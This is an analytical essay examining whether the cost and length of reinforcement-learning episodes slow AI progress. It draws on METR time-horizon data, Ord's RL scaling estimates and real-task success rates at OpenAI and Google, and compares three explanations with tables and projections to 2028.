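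METR's investigation of Anthropic offers indirect evidence on whether waiting already limits research. After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, measured by the company's own index of benchmark scores. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

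Yet staff who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Waiting for experiments could account for part of the difference. Suppose that half of a project consists of work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half of waiting that stays the same. The whole project then goes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.85 times as fast.

The equal split is invented, and the staff may have overestimated their productivity. The two figures also have different baselines, because Anthropic already used AI in its research before October 2025.

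Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR also gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration. Rodriguez notes that the finding applies to tasks that are easy to measure.

### What more computation buys

If long episodes raise the cost of training, developers can pay more, provided the extra training is worth the money. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to estimate the return on extra training. Using 100 times as much computation for inference, which lets the finished model think for longer, raised scores on AIME mathematics problems from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised them from about 33 to 66 percent.

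The second line rises about half as steeply, so a developer needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain:

increase in training computation = (increase in inference computation)²

A 100-fold increase in inference therefore has the same effect as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, and a threefold increase in inference has the same effect as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord's figure of 10,000 is rounded. At 33 points per factor of 100, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times the computation. OpenAI's later chart for o3, where the score rises from 26 to 88 percent over a factor of 10,000, implies that the same gain takes about 7,400 times the computation.

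Poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost. The table below follows Ord's reasoning and expresses computation in units of one pre-training run:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training | Increase in total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

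Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the row above, which should produce the same improvement each time, but the total cost of training rises steeply once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training. xAI indicated that it had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. In October 2025, Ord believed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it, and that one more tenfold increase would be the last cheap one. He estimated that another improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which no company could afford.

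Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that these figures rest on a few points read from charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study, which used much less computation than o1 or o3, an improved training method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in computation. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. OpenAI had little reason to make its early runs efficient, since they were a small part of the cost. Developers have since put much of their effort into extending reinforcement learning to new kinds of tasks.

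The cost of using models is also falling. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. This should make training episodes cheaper. Frontier developers may save less, because they train their newest models on tasks that earlier models could not do.

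Ord's estimate comes from mathematics problems that can be answered quickly and checked with almost no effort. Tasks that take hours to carry out and a lot of effort to verify could give a worse return, but nobody has published a comparable curve for them.

### Has progress slowed?

Patel did not say how large the slowdown would be or when it would start. If the effect were large, METR's time horizon should have grown more slowly after his essay. The following table shows the doubling time between successive models. The first four horizons come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The horizon for GPT-6 Astra is an assumed 40-hour work week, because *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model can complete tasks of about that length.

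| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 4.0 months |

The time horizon has grown about as fast since mid-2025 as in the months before, and faster than in 2023 and 2024. Other estimates roughly agree. In its January revision of its tests, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would be a 17-fold increase per year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, or an eightfold increase per year. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's update of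 November 2026, or a tenfold increase per year.

The differences between these rates mean little. METR's January revision lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which by itself makes the trend steeper. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent results by up to 20 percent, or only about a third of one doubling.

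Estimates for single models are much less certain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. Even if GPT-5's figure were exact, the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from about six weeks to eight months. METR also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks but still described these abilities as getting harder to measure.

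The trend rules out a dramatic slowdown on these tasks, at least up to horizons of several hours, but progress might have been even faster without long episodes.

### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's original tasks were all scored automatically. In a passage quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR's researchers acknowledge that this excludes much open-ended work that requires judgment. They add that no task involves other agents and that very few penalize mistakes heavily. The trend therefore provides no evidence about work that takes people several days to check, or whose results appear months later. Most of the tasks are also in software, while Patel's forecast was about computer use.

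The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, so it can also rise much faster than episode length. Suppose the horizon quadruples from 3 to 12 hours, while agents go from taking half as long as humans to taking a quarter as long. Episodes at the limit of the agents' ability then only double, from 1.5 to 3 hours. Developers may also have trained on shorter tasks that taught the same skills.

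METR's November update included work that depends more on judgment. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. METR's results fit this explanation, but models may also struggle with judgment for other reasons.

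### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

The benchmark trend can be checked against developers' own records. In September 2026, OpenAI published its models' monthly success rates on real research tasks of different lengths from January to July. The writer Ramez Naam concluded that the models' time horizon at an 80 percent success rate had stayed near 15 minutes throughout.

OpenAI has since released a longer series with a new method, and Google DeepMind has published a similar chart for a single period. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam puts the 80 percent horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He raised OpenAI's own figure because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and some failures came from faulty tools. He no longer describes OpenAI's horizon as flat, but says it grew far more slowly from June to October than the usual extrapolations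 predict.

According to Naam, those extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 9 and 6 hours. These horizons come from a rule of thumb that converts a general capability score into task length, and METR did not measure them. The highest 80 percent horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

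Much of that difference may come from how the two sides measure length. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would shrink a 15-fold gap to 1.5-fold and the 33-fold gap to about 3-fold. Even without this adjustment, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

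The slow growth is harder to explain away because a constant difference in measurement would not affect it, though a change in the tasks would. As models improve, researchers probably give them vaguer and more difficult assignments, which lowers the success rate at every task length. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would avoid this problem.

In May 2025, Douglas and Bricken expected that within a year AI agents would do close to a day's work for a junior software engineer, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. Their forecast was right if measured by METR's 50 percent horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but too optimistic if measured by the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's real tasks.

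### Three explanations

Benchmark results have kept improving quickly, while progress on real research tasks and tasks of judgment looks slower. There are at least three ways to reconcile this with the cost of long episodes, and they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Long tasks with quick checks | Tasks with slow checks | When progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and engineering offset the cost | Improve while budgets and efficiency grow fast enough | Improve too, but at a higher price | When episodes become more expensive faster than budgets and efficiency grow |
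| Slow checking is the main limit | Keep improving | Lag behind, even with much more computation | Already, but only on these tasks |
| Episodes are still short enough | Improve now and slow down later | Slow down sooner, since checking adds to the wait | When episodes last days or weeks |

**Offsetting the cost of long episodes.** Ord estimates that by October 2025 developers had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training cost. An increase that large would have paid for many long episodes. Better scheduling, such as QwenGyre's, also got more training out of the same machines.

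This growth cannot continue at the same rate once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training computation. According to Patel's essay, the computation used to train leading models grows just over fourfold per year. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the computation per episode rises in proportion, each episode needs eight times as much computation after a year. A developer could then run only about half as many episodes as the year before, unless efficiency doubled. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for a similar reason, though there is no sign of one yet in the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November.

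This explanation would be hard to defend if progress slowed while budgets and efficiency were still growing faster than the cost of episodes. Outsiders can hardly test this at present because leading developers do not publish how many episodes they run or how much the episodes cost.

If slow checking holds back AI progress, we would expect the weak results on judgment in METR's update and the slow progress in robotics, which Brown attributes to the much slower research cycle with physical machines. Douglas similarly predicted in the interview that AI would do Nobel-worthy work before it wrote a Pulitzer-worthy novel, because scientific work has more intermediate results that someone can verify.

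Brown's best counterexample is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. There is no simple test for whether a report is good, yet he considers the product very successful. Judge models and rubrics may therefore extend training to much of the work that is now slow to check, but they cannot speed up a clinical trial or a subscription renewal. If this explanation is right, models should start to improve at a task soon after someone finds a quick and accurate way to score it, even if the episodes remain long.

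Episodes are still short enough to limit the force of Brown's argument, but it becomes much more serious as they lengthen from hours to weeks. The next table uses the hypothetical run of 50 updates and assumes that agents take a sixth as long as humans, as the rough comparison for GPT-6 Astra suggested. It leaves out checking and update time. The last column allows staleness of up to seven updates.

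| Human time for the task | Episode length | 50 updates, fresh episodes | 50 updates, staleness up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2 hours | 4 days | 12.5 hours |
| One work week (40 hours) | 6.7 hours | 14 days | 1.7 days |
| One work month (167 hours) | 28 hours | 58 days | 7 days |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 333 hours | 694 days | 87 days |

A run of this size still fits into an ordinary development schedule if each task would take a person up to a month. If each would take a year, even the asynchronous run takes almost three months, so researchers could do only about four such runs in a row per year. Going from week-long to year-long tasks takes 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years at one doubling every four months. The limit would therefore start to matter around the second half of 2028, or about ten months earlier if agents worked no faster than people.

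Developers could postpone this by training on shorter tasks or starting episodes in the middle, so a continued rise after 2028 would not prove that full-length episodes take little time or compute. A clearer sign would be a general slowdown on long tasks with automatic scoring while performance on short tasks continued to improve.

Patel's tax return would take a manager a week, so an agent might finish it in less than seven hours. In training, a simulated supplier can answer emails immediately, and a program can compare the finished return with a known correct one. If this explanation is right, episode length alone would not prevent a developer from training an agent for the task by 2028.
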